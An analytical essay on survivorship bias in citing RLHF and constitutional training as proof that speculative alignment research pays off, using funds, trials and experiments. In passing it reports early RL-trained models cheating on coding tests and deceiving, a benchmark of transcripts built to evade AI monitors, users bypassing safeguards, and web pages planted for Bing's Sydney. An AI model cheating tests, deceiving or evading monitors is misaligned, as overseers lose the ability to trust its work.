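# Survivorship bias in success stories of alignment research that became products

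## What are the success stories, and what are they used to argue?

Survivorship bias is the error of estimating a success rate from cases that are visible because they succeeded. It may affect common beliefs about AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than today's. Two methods from that field have been used in commercial products. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train ChatGPT, and Anthropic uses constitutional training for its Claude models. People who want companies to fund more alignment research cite these methods as evidence that such work pays for itself. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how many other projects began with similar hopes and failed.

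Much of the research that needs funding is speculative. It addresses a problem that researchers expect to matter later, and no product needs it when it begins. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives one reason for a company to fund such work. It argues that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps starting within a decade, and that the evidence for this is strong enough to justify serious preparation. Anthropic also conceded that almost everyone who had said such things about their own work had been wrong. This is a small example of base-rate reasoning, because it counts the failed predictions along with the few that came true.

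This kind of preparation makes sense even if current models behave well. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which its author adapted from an internal Anthropic document, says that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but still argues that alignment is hard and unsolved.

Companies also have a commercial reason to do alignment research. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2022) that alignment was critical to the company's mission of building artificial general intelligence, a single system able to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. Fortune also reported that the language model GPT-3, the only product OpenAI sold, already had an alignment problem. The same research could therefore serve both a hypothetical future system and paying customers. This makes it hard to tell, years later, whether a project was speculative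 when it began.

### The two methods

RLHF starts with a model that has learned from large amounts of text and can answer questions, but may produce obscenities in its answers. Jessica Dai explains in *The Artificiality of Alignment* that the model writes two responses, a person picks the better one, and many such choices are used to train a second model, the "preference model", to predict human preferences. Developers then train the original model to produce outputs that the preference model scores highly.

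Constitutional training keeps most of this process but replaces many of the human judgements with an AI model's. Developers write down principles, and the model compares responses against them. Dai quotes one principle, under which the model judges which response shows goals in line with humanity's wellbeing instead of the AI's own interests. Anthropic published the method in 2022 as Constitutional AI.

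### The argument from past success

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Past speculative alignment research became valuable in products.
2. The speculative alignment research that companies fund today resembles that past research.
3. So today's speculative research will probably pay off too.

Hardly anyone states the argument this baldly. The closest example is *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, a 2025 essay by AE Studio, a company that does alignment research on approaches it considers neglected. AE Studio disputes the "alignment tax", the idea that making a system safe takes extra money or reduces performance, so that the careful developer loses to the careless one. It argues that the tax can be negative, and writes that "the core analogy here might be to RLHF". On its account, researchers developed RLHF to make models less toxic and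 dangerous, but it also made models better at tasks and conversation, so competition was enough to make the leading laboratories adopt it, whether or not they cared about alignment.

The essay adds ten recent papers in which techniques that arguably count as alignment also improved performance. In one, a small add-on model corrects a larger model's answers. In another, models trained to criticise wrong solutions to mathematics problems became better at mathematics. AE Studio uses these cases to argue that governments and companies should fund neglected alignment research on a large scale, in the style of DARPA, the American defence research agency known for backing risky projects.

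The inference from past successes to future ones is clearest in the discussion beneath an earlier AE Studio post, *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). A reader objected that RLHF improves performance only because of how developers happen to apply it, and suspected that models would be even more capable if the judges rewarded helpfulness alone and ignored harm. AE Studio replied that RLHF by its nature improves both safety and performance, and that it seemed "very likely that there are more undiscovered approaches" like it, invented for safety and then adopted by companies that could not do without them. This reply moves from premises 1 and 2 to the conclusion, and RLHF is the only method it offers as a clear case.

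AE Studio still makes the case that alignment "improves capability while cordoning off dangerous knowledge", which is how its *Media & writing* page sums up a July 2026 piece in the *Wall Street Journal*.

It would be unfair, though, to say AE Studio believes most such research succeeds. The 2025 essay says that nobody expects every technique to have a negative tax, and it allows that "the vast majority of outlier hunches" may fail. AE Studio's current website describes its method as "many shots on goal", each with perhaps a small chance of mattering. This portfolio argument can hold despite a low success rate if the few successes are large enough, but the numbered argument can't, because it concludes that the research will *probably* yield a return. RLHF is used to support the numbered argument, as a sign that alignment work tends to improve products, and the portfolio argument, as an example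 of the rare big win. AE Studio also has a stake in the matter, since its website invites funders to get in touch.

### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is more cautious, and most of it assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models. Section 6.2 discusses the benefits of Anthropic being a leading AI developer. The company argues that one benefit is its ability to develop risk-reducing practices, lower their cost while staying competitive, and then "export" them to other developers.

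For example, Anthropic says it has developed methods for assessing and improving alignment that are "now widely used", and names three. Constitutional AI is the training method described above. Petri is an open-source auditing tool that researchers use to measure failures such as deception and sycophancy in a model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a model's internal activity into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that people can interpret each one. "Widely used" means rather different things for these methods, because Constitutional AI shapes the model that customers talk to, while the other two are tools for examining models.

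A few lines further down, Anthropic states that much of its technical safety research is about scientific understanding and preparation for longer-term risks, and not immediately about tangible ways of reducing risk. The list therefore includes both successes and speculative work, but Anthropic draws no inference from one to the other. It does not claim that the three methods were speculative when they began, and it gives no figure for the share of its projects that reached wide use. It accurately titles the list "Some examples so far". Elsewhere, Anthropic has called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

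The examples also change with the occasion. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the benefits section of the company's August report. The summary mentions work on model character and welfare, support for state safety laws and the delayed release of a powerful model, but none of February's three methods. That is fine for a list of illustrations, but readers cannot treat the list as a sample and calculate a success rate from it.

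### Where selection can enter

The choice of cases can introduce selection bias at premise 1. Someone who looks for valuable alignment research by starting from successful products will find only research that reached a product, whatever the true success rate. AE Studio's comparisons from outside AI have the same weakness. The essay cites the F-16 fighter, whose designers had to overcome military leaders who thought them naïve, as well as jumping genes, continental drift and neural networks as breakthroughs from the fringe. A version for the forum LessWrong, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, uses solar and wind power. These are real cases of dismissed ideas that succeeded, but they don't show how many dismissed ideas deserved to be dismissed.

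The other opening is premise 2, where someone has to decide which projects count as similar. The April and May 2026 entries on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* show how much room this leaves for judgement. "Model Spec Midtraining" trains models to understand the document that sets out how they should behave, and "Teaching Claude Why" studies how well safety training carries over to new situations. Both seem closely related to constitutional training. The blog also lists a benchmark of transcripts designed to evade AI monitors and a technique for getting a model to report behaviours it picked up in training. It is unclear whether RLHF's record should count as evidence for these two projects.

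Whether newer alignment projects belong to the same class as RLHF depends on how the class is defined. If it is "ways of training a model towards stated preferences or principles", they probably don't. If it is "alignment research at AI companies", they do, but then the past record must also include every earlier project that fits that description, even the forgotten ones. The tempting mistake is to define the class narrowly when looking back, so that it holds RLHF and little else, and broadly when looking forward.

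Some critics would reject the comparison for another reason. They doubt that the famous cases were speculative safety research. Dai thinks that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise", and remarks that focus groups were the original human feedback. A former OpenAI researcher argues in *What just happened?* that the company's RLHF papers differ very little from the work a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have done. Both writers are openly critical of the companies, and a method's usefulness to a product does not show why people began work on it. Still, if they are even half right, the success of RLHF is mainly evidence about applied work on language models, and weak evidence about research on, say, deception by systems that nobody has built.

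### Four levels of payoff

The argument also leaves open what "pay off" means. At least four tests are in play:

1. The method works as its authors published it.
2. A company uses it in a system that it ships.
3. It has commercial value that someone can measure.
4. It reduces risk from later, stronger models.

A method can pass one of these tests without passing the earlier ones. An auditing tool that stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model would pass level 4 without being part of any product.

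The evidence for RLHF is stronger at some levels than at others. It passes level 1. In a 2022 paper that AE Studio quotes at length, Anthropic reported that its RLHF training improved the capabilities of large models, though models below about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) showed some alignment tax. It passes level 2 because the major laboratories adopted it. Level 3 is less certain, because adoption does not show how much revenue RLHF produced. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" at the time, and that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well.

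At level 4, AE Studio itself rates RLHF poorly. Its 2024 post says that the method "probably won't scale". Its website now says that RLHF and similar methods shape how a model behaves without aligning "the model underneath", and that users get around the safeguards of new models within hours of release. So AE Studio uses RLHF as its core analogy for commercial success but does not think it solves the alignment problem.

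Others are less severe. Christiano argues that practical experience with RLHF will help engineers carry out later alignment proposals, even very different ones, which would be an indirect pass. Jan Leike, who also worked on RLHF at OpenAI, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests or showed high rates of deception, but he thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. Neither view settles whether RLHF passes level 4, because Leike's examples concern reinforcement learning in general and nobody can directly observe how a method performs on models that do not exist yet.

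Another commenter on the 2024 post explained the gap between levels 3 and 4 by pointing out that alignment work might make AI more useful on average even if a safe version of very powerful AI remained harder to build than a dangerous one. A company that pays for research on the problems of future models wants a result at level 4. RLHF and constitutional training are mainly evidence about level 2, and perhaps about level 3, so even a fair count of such cases would not be enough to justify that research.

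## How does citing only successes distort the estimated payoff rate?

Estimating the payoff rate fairly requires counting failures as well as successes. Failures are usually harder to find, because a company has much less reason to announce a method its researchers tried and dropped than one that improved its product. The resulting error is simple to calculate under a few assumptions.

### The selection formula

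Let *p* be the true payoff rate, the share of all projects started that pay off at whichever level someone has chosen to count. Let *s* be the chance that a success becomes known, and *f* the chance that a failure does. Out of 100 projects, 100*p* succeed and 100*ps* of these become known. The other 100(1 − *p*) fail, and 100(1 − *p*)*f* of them become known. Someone who counts only the known projects will therefore see this success rate:

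observed rate = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *s* and *f* are equal, they cancel out, and the observed rate equals the true rate. Missing projects don't inflate the estimate on average, as long as failures go missing no more often than successes.

In a hypothetical case, a company starts 40 speculative projects and 4 pay off. Everyone hears about those 4. Of the 36 failures, 4 also become known, perhaps because the researchers wrote candid blog posts about them. An outsider who knows of only these 8 projects would estimate a payoff rate of 50%, when the true rate is 10%, even if all 8 accounts are accurate.

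The formula is easier to handle as odds (successes per failure):

observed odds = true odds × (*s* / *f*)

In the invented case the true odds are 1 to 9. A success is nine times as likely as a failure to become known, because *s* is 1 and *f* is 4/36, or 1/9. The observed odds are therefore 1 to 1. To get back to the true rate from an observed rate *q*, turn the formula round:

true rate = *qf* / (*qf* + (1 − *q*)*s*)

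With *q* at 50%, this gives 10% again.

The hard part is knowing *f*. A method that ends up in a product with millions of users is difficult to miss, so *s* is probably close to 1 for successes of that kind. Companies do keep some valuable methods secret, but even if half of the successes stayed hidden, the estimate in the example would rise only from 10% to 18%. By contrast, *f* could plausibly be a half or a hundredth, and the answer changes enormously:

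| Share of failures that become known (*f*) | True rate, if the observed rate is 50% and *s* is 1 |
|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 33% |
| 1 in 9 | 10% |
| 1 in 50 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |

Measuring *f* requires knowing how many projects failed, and anyone who knew that could calculate the payoff rate directly. The inverted formula is therefore mostly useful for showing what you would have to believe about unseen failures to accept a given rate. Measuring the rate itself requires a cohort, which is a list of projects fixed at the start and followed to the end, with some allowance for projects too young to judge.

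At the extreme, *f* is zero. AE Studio's list of ten papers in which alignment techniques improved performance is one example, since AE Studio chose the papers for that result. Another is the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for odd-sounding research that later proved valuable. The observed rate in such a list is 100% whatever the true rate, and the inverted formula gives zero divided by zero, so the true rate can't be recovered from the list alone.

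### Mutual funds

In one case from finance, researchers went back and found the failures. Fund companies tend to close poor funds or merge them into better ones, and many commercial databases cover only the funds still operating. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) instead tracked every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to work out what its investors received.

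In *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues collected data on all the diversified American share funds they could identify from 1962 to 1995. Of the 2,071 funds, 725 had disappeared by the end of that period. The missing funds had trailed the survivors by about 4 percentage points a year.

The bias was larger in longer samples. Leaving out funds that had closed raised the average annual return by only 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, but by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. Funds tend to close after several bad years rather than one, so more of the poor performers have time to close over a longer period. If abandoned research projects also disappear from the record gradually, a success story covering ten years will leave out more failures than one covering a single year.

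Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara (2026), in *US Active/Passive Barometer Year-End 2025*, counted 485 actively managed funds that held a broad mix of large American companies 20 years earlier. Only 36.5% of them survived the 20 years, and 6.4% both survived and beat the average index fund. Someone who looked only at the surviving funds would divide 6.4 by 36.5 and conclude that 17.5% had succeeded, nearly three times the true figure. In the selection formula, *s* is 1 and *f* is about 0.32, which means the estimate is this far off even with about a third of the failures still visible.

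Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026), the mid-year update to the same series, can give the lower figure because it divides by the number of funds at the start of the period, including those that later closed. Nobody keeps a public list like that for alignment projects. A closed fund had customers and published prices, but a research idea that a small team tried for a few months may leave no trace outside the company. Without data I can only guess, but I would be surprised if *f* were as high for alignment research as it is for funds.

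Disappearance isn't a perfect sign of failure, though. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 23% of the worst-performing quarter of American share funds merged or closed within the following five years, but so did 10% of the best-performing quarter. Likewise, it would be wrong to assume that every forgotten alignment project was bad.

### What one success can show

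Suppose an outsider knows how many projects a company started but has heard about only one result, a success. How much should that change the outsider's estimate of the payoff rate?

Suppose again that there are 40 projects, that they succeed or fail independently, and that any success would become known. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If the true rate is 20%, the chance is 99.99%. At least one success is therefore only about 1.15 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one, a figure called the likelihood ratio. An outsider who initially thought the two rates equally likely should raise the probability of the higher one from 50% to 53%.

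Knowing of a second success helps a little. The chance of at least two successes is 60% at the lower rate and 99.9% at the higher one, a ratio of about 1.7, which would raise the same outsider's confidence in the higher rate from 50% to 62%. Someone who knows only about RLHF and constitutional training, alignment research's two famous successes, is in roughly this position.

On their own, the two successes weakly favour the 20% rate over the 5% rate. If we also knew that none of the other 38 projects had paid off, the evidence would favour the 5% rate by about 43 to 1.

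A single genuine success shows that speculative alignment research can produce a valuable product, though whether RLHF is a genuine case is a separate question. A success is also evidence against extremely low payoff rates. If the true rate were one in a thousand, 40 projects would have only a 4% chance of producing at least one success.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the number of attempts. With five projects instead of 40, the chance of at least one success is 23% at the lower rate and 67% at the higher one, so the ratio rises to about 3. Someone who wants to rely on the success stories could strengthen their case by arguing that very few alignment projects existed when RLHF began. That would be reasonable, but it depends on the number of projects started, which the stories leave out.

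### Why risky work looks good

Selection can also change which kind of work looks best. Jerker Denrell made this argument about management in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn from other companies, but they can observe only the survivors, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of those. Denrell argued that risky practices can then appear to improve performance even if they have no relation to it among all the companies that tried them.

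In an invented example, ten companies gamble and ten are cautious. Five of the gamblers gain 10, the other five lose 10, and the cautious companies all break even, so both groups average zero. If the five losers go out of business, the remaining gamblers have gained 10 each, and gambling looks like the better strategy.

Most speculative research projects produce nothing that a company can use, and a few may produce a great deal, while routine engineering gives smaller, steadier gains. Someone comparing only the surviving projects would prefer speculative work even if the two were equally productive on average. Denrell found that the same distortion makes putting resources into a few large bets look better than spreading them around. It may also affect arguments that use RLHF to recommend a particular research agenda.

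The personal qualities in success stories have the same problem. In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) describes a seminar at which Denrell heard that entrepreneurs who start several companies are unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought someone would also need these qualities "in order to fail spectacularly", because a bad idea costs far more if its champion refuses to drop it and persuades others to pay. The same objection applies to AE Studio's F-16 example.

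Denrell shows how a false pattern can arise among successful companies, but not that every such pattern is false. Risky research may really be the better investment, but the survivors would look the same if it weren't.

### Do readers correct for selection?

Selective citation would matter little if readers discounted success stories, for example by treating them as inspiration or by recalling failures that the author left out. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that tested whether readers do this.

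They recruited 1,650 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and registered their analysis plan in advance. Participants bet on which of two unnamed founders, one a college graduate and the other a dropout, had built a "unicorn", a start-up valued at more than $1 billion. A correct bet could earn a $1 bonus on top of the 50-cent fee.

Before betting, one group saw five successful founders who had graduated, another saw five who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. Both sets of founders came from Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp, which each had at least one founder of each kind. Of Spotify's founders, for example, Martin Lorentzon graduated and Daniel Ek did not. The choice of companies therefore could not explain any difference between the first two groups.

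Lifchits and colleagues also told participants about the selection. Both groups that saw examples read that not everyone agreed with the claim and that plenty of unicorns had founders of the opposite kind. In a comprehension check, they were asked to confirm that the examples were there *because* the founders had graduated or, in the other group, had dropped out. Participants also had to acknowledge that the founders in the bet would come from a representative database that excluded the examples. The main analysis kept only the 1,317 people who passed all these checks.

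The examples swayed them anyway:

| Examples shown | Participants | Bet on the graduate | At least "fairly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five graduates | 451 | 87% | 85% |
| None | 460 | 47% | 74% |
| Five dropouts | 406 | 32% | 78% |

The gap between the two groups that saw examples was 55 percentage points. Seeing examples of graduates moved bets 40 points from the no-examples group, while seeing examples of dropouts moved them only 15 points the other way. Including the people who had failed the checks gave similar results.

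About half of the graduate group and a third of the dropout group also came up with a causal explanation of their own, such as that graduates are persistent or that dropouts are creative. In the graduate group, 85% of the explanations favoured graduates, against 38% in the dropout group. People seem to find it easy to explain whichever pattern they have seen, so explanations of why RLHF succeeded should be treated with caution, even when they sound sensible.

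The experiment shows that warnings did not remove the effect, but it can't show how much they reduced it, because every participant who saw examples also received the warnings. Lifchits and colleagues suspect that ordinary success stories, which have a richer narrative and fewer caveats, are even more persuasive, but they did not test this. They also cite earlier studies in which prompting people to think about missing evidence did help. The stakes were tiny, since each founder had a 1 in 500 chance of winning the participant the dollar, which made a bet worth about a fifth of a cent. Forcing a choice between two options may have exaggerated the effect, although the confidence ratings suggest that few people were guessing.

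These bets are indirect evidence about how a company sets its research budget. The participants chose between two kinds of founder rather than estimating a payoff rate, and research managers know much more about their field than most people know about start-ups. Still, a manager who has heard only about RLHF and constitutional training has had less warning than the participants had.

The same paper explains that a list of successes can be informative if the successes weren't chosen because they share a favoured feature. A list of valuable AI methods that began with safety researchers leaves out both the failures and the successes that began elsewhere. A representative sample of all commercially valuable AI methods would leave out only the failures. If alignment projects made up 5% of all AI research projects and had produced 10% of the valuable methods, we could tell without identifying any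 failures that their payoff rate was twice the average.

This applies Bayes' theorem and is a useful way to work around the missing failures, but it gives only a relative rate and needs a good estimate of alignment's share of all projects. The examples in the experiment met neither condition, since the researchers had picked them to fit. The appendix concludes that all participants could validly infer from them about the share of dropouts among successful founders is that it isn't zero.

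### Publication bias and hindsight bias

People often confuse survivorship bias with publication bias. Publication bias arises when a finished study's results determine whether it is published. In survivorship bias, projects, funds or companies drop out of view because they ended. A thriving alignment team causes no survivorship bias, but it can still cause publication bias by not publishing its disappointing experiments.

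Antidepressant trials provide an unusually clear measurement because drug companies had to register their trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when seeking approval. *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a review, reports that the FDA judged 38 of 74 registered trials to be positive, and that journals published 37 of those 38. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, 23 of the 74 trials had unpublished results, so 14 of the 36 trials that were not positive were published.

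A reader who found every published trial and classified each as the FDA had would see 37 positive results out of 51, or 73%. The true share was 51%. The selection formula also applies here, with *s* at 97% and *f* at 39%. This comparison somewhat understates the problem, because some published articles also reported their analyses selectively and so looked better than the FDA's versions.

Unlike survivorship bias, hindsight bias can occur even when the record is complete. It is the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which participants gave the actual outcome an average probability of 61% under hindsight instructions and 50% under foresight instructions. Denrell told Krakovsky about a related habit, in which people call much the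 same decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly.

A list of every alignment project started would address survivorship bias, and a commitment to publish whatever each project finds would address publication bias. Neither would prevent hindsight bias, such as looking back at RLHF and deciding that its commercial value had been obvious all along. To test whether it was obvious, we would need forecasts that people wrote down before ChatGPT existed.

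## How much of RLHF's commercial success is owed to speculative alignment research?

RLHF counts as a payoff from speculative alignment research only if the research was speculative when it began and the commercial success depended on it. The early papers meet the first condition fairly well. The second is harder to judge because RLHF drew on older academic work and OpenAI might have built a popular chatbot without it. Paul Christiano, who led much of the research, thinks it made little commercial difference at the time.

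### Earlier work on learning from preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. Defining the reward is easy for a game with a score but hard for most other tasks. Academics were using human judgement to supply the reward years before OpenAI existed.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), from the University of Texas at Austin, presented a system called TAMER. A person watches a program attempt a task and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict these signals, then picks the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone wanted people who can't write code to be able to teach machines. They also wanted to avoid expensive trial and error, and gave the example of a self-driving car, which should not learn by crashing into barriers.

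Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, who worked at French research institutions, used rankings instead in *APRIL* (2012). They were thinking of robot swarms, where an expert can recognise good behaviour by the whole swarm but can't write a reward for each robot. The expert watches a new behaviour and says whether it beats the best one so far, and the algorithm updates its model of what the expert wants. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn two simulated tasks. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues published a formal framework for preference-based reinforcement learning in the same year.

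The central idea of RLHF came from people interested in robots and ease of use. The papers by Knox and Stone and by Akrour and colleagues present neither a commercial product nor a plan for controlling superhuman AI.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind took up the idea in 2017. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no products, and Google owned DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) acknowledged that its algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's and described its main contribution as scale. Akrour's group had relied on hand-coded features, while the new system used deep neural networks and could handle Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts. People trained the system by comparing pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an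 hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives a practical motive and a safety motive for learning from human feedback. It is unclear how to write a reward function for cleaning a table, and a crude one may produce a robot that scores well without doing what people want. Christiano and colleagues connected this problem to concerns about AI systems whose objectives conflict with human values.

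Christiano explains his own reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023. He had first written about the approach in 2015 and saw RLHF as the basic version of more ambitious methods in which AI systems would help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. He recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical. His work fits the definition of speculative research well, because no product needed the method and the problem that most interested him lay in the future.

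He wanted to try language models next. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up, and his plan to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 proved far too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in 2017, started a larger team in 2018. The team published its first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise text, and argued that the work mattered "both from a capability and safety perspective". They expected it to improve capability in tasks such as dialogue, where no formula captures what makes a good answer, and thought it mattered for safety because people would need language to supervise advanced AI.

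Commercial use of RLHF became a realistic prospect around 2020. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) still gave longer-term worries about misaligned AI as part of its motivation. But Christiano recalls that the project refined the method until it "seemed to be production-ready", and that some of the team then began applying it in production.

That effort led to InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). The researchers were members of OpenAI's alignment team, but they trained the model largely on requests from the company's customers and tested it on requests from other customers. They wrote that they were improving current systems "instead of focusing abstractly" on systems that did not yet exist. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, RLHF was part of product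 development, whatever its origins.

### How the method works

The InstructGPT version has three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation learning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and the developers train a language model to imitate them. The other two are the familiar steps of RLHF. The developers train the preference model, usually called the reward model, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that it scores highly.

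The reward model gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). It converts the difference between two scores into a probability that a person will prefer response A to response B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in the same way. During training, the loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the model gave A a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss.

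To save time, Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeller to rank between four and nine responses at once, which yields six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

The last stage needs a safeguard, because the reward model is only an imperfect copy of human judgement. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the language model drifts from its starting point:

reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)]

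Here ρ is the model before reinforcement learning, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and π is ten times as likely as ρ to give a response, the penalty lowers that response's reward by 0.23. Ziegler and colleagues took this penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others. When they removed it, the model produced strings of cheerful nonsense that the reward function scored highly.

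Stiennon and colleagues measured the same problem by training models with weaker and weaker penalties. Summaries improved at first but got worse with further optimisation, even though the reward model predicted that people would like them more. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

### What InstructGPT showed

The best-known result is that labellers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This compares the whole three-stage process with no extra training, so it can't isolate the effect of the last two stages, which distinguish RLHF from imitation.

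Ouyang and colleagues also reported comparisons that separate them:

| Alternative to InstructGPT | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt containing examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 after imitation learning only | 73% |

The last row is the most direct test of Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. Labellers chose InstructGPT almost three times as often as its imitation-only counterpart.

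The reward model's formula can be used to roughly divide the gain between imitation and the stages after it. An 85% preference rate corresponds to a score difference of 1.73, and the exact rate in the last row, 73.4%, corresponds to 1.02. On that scale, the later stages produced about 59% of the improvement over GPT-3 and imitation produced 41%. These shares are approximate because the preference rates are not fully consistent. Ouyang and colleagues ranked imitation above careful prompting, yet InstructGPT beat both by about the same margin.

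The comparison also favours RLHF. The imitation model learned from demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, while InstructGPT also learned from human rankings for about 33,000 more. Some of InstructGPT's advantage may come from this additional human work. Stiennon and colleagues faced a similar problem in 2020. Their small RLHF model beat the original human-written summaries 61% of the time, while an imitation model ten times its size did so 43% of the time. But the imitation model had learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts, and the team said it could not afford an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for comparison.

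A preference rate also measures how often people favour one response, not how much better it is or what they would pay for it. So the experiments are evidence against the claim that imitation does "nearly as well" on quality, but they don't show whether it would have been good enough to sell.

### Christiano and his critic

The comments under Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* contain an unusually detailed argument on this question. The post defends early RLHF research against the charge that it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano therefore had a reason to play down the research's commercial effect and his critics had a reason to play it up, which is the reverse of the usual incentives in a success story.

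His main opponent, whom he calls Oliver in a footnote, was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF mattered little to the bottom line. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and Oliver thought RLHF was almost the only thing that distinguished it from GPT-3. Oliver guessed that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI research and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies at least $5 billion for RLHF.

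Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly for other reasons. OpenAI had made it a conversational assistant for ordinary users instead of a tool for developers, and it was easy to try. Most people also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, so ChatGPT came as a shock. He thought imitation learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

Christiano and Oliver disagreed less about the $10 billion than it first appeared. Christiano initially objected that if ChatGPT deserved so much credit, and Google's decisions, better chips, GPT-3 and everything else deserved similar credit, the total would far exceed actual investment. In reply, Oliver roughly estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion and guessed that $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation depended on products. The $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that amount.

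Christiano accepted that an increase of 2% to 5% in total investment was plausible. He also corrected his own objection, noting that independent causes combine by adding their variances rather than their effect sizes. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Another commenter thought Oliver's investment totals were much too high.

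They then estimated how much ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Christiano guessed that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. Oliver estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI. Christiano's "wild" guess was that all his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AGI by a few days. None of these figures comes from a model that anyone could check, so they are best read as personal beliefs.

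### Was imitation good enough to sell?

Each side pointed to a pair of real systems. Christiano's pair was text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two OpenAI models available to developers before ChatGPT. Commenters citing OpenAI's documentation said the company had trained only the second with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons suggesting that the second was better by a real but modest amount.

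The comparison with text-davinci-002 is weaker evidence than it looks, because that model had also learned from human feedback. OpenAI had trained it to imitate model outputs that human reviewers rated highly, which some commenters would call a type of reinforcement learning. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the final stage of RLHF than about the value of collecting human judgements. It was also unclear whether the two models had the same initial training. Users also disagreed about how good ChatGPT was. One found it far better at dialogue than text-davinci-002, while another thought it roughly equal to text-davinci-003 and more annoying.

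Oliver compared ChatGPT with Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for hostile conversations. He believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable". If that were right, ChatGPT would owe its commercial viability to RLHF.

But his account of Sydney's training relied on guesses by Gwern, an independent writer on AI. Another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. That suggests Microsoft did imitation learning badly. Sydney could also search the web, and users were deliberately planting pages for it to find. The two products differed in so many ways that we can learn little about RLHF from comparing them.

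To reconcile the evidence, one commenter suggested that RLHF might add only modestly to a model's good answers but do much more to prevent terrible ones, which may matter most to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. This is plausible, and average preference scores could miss the effect.

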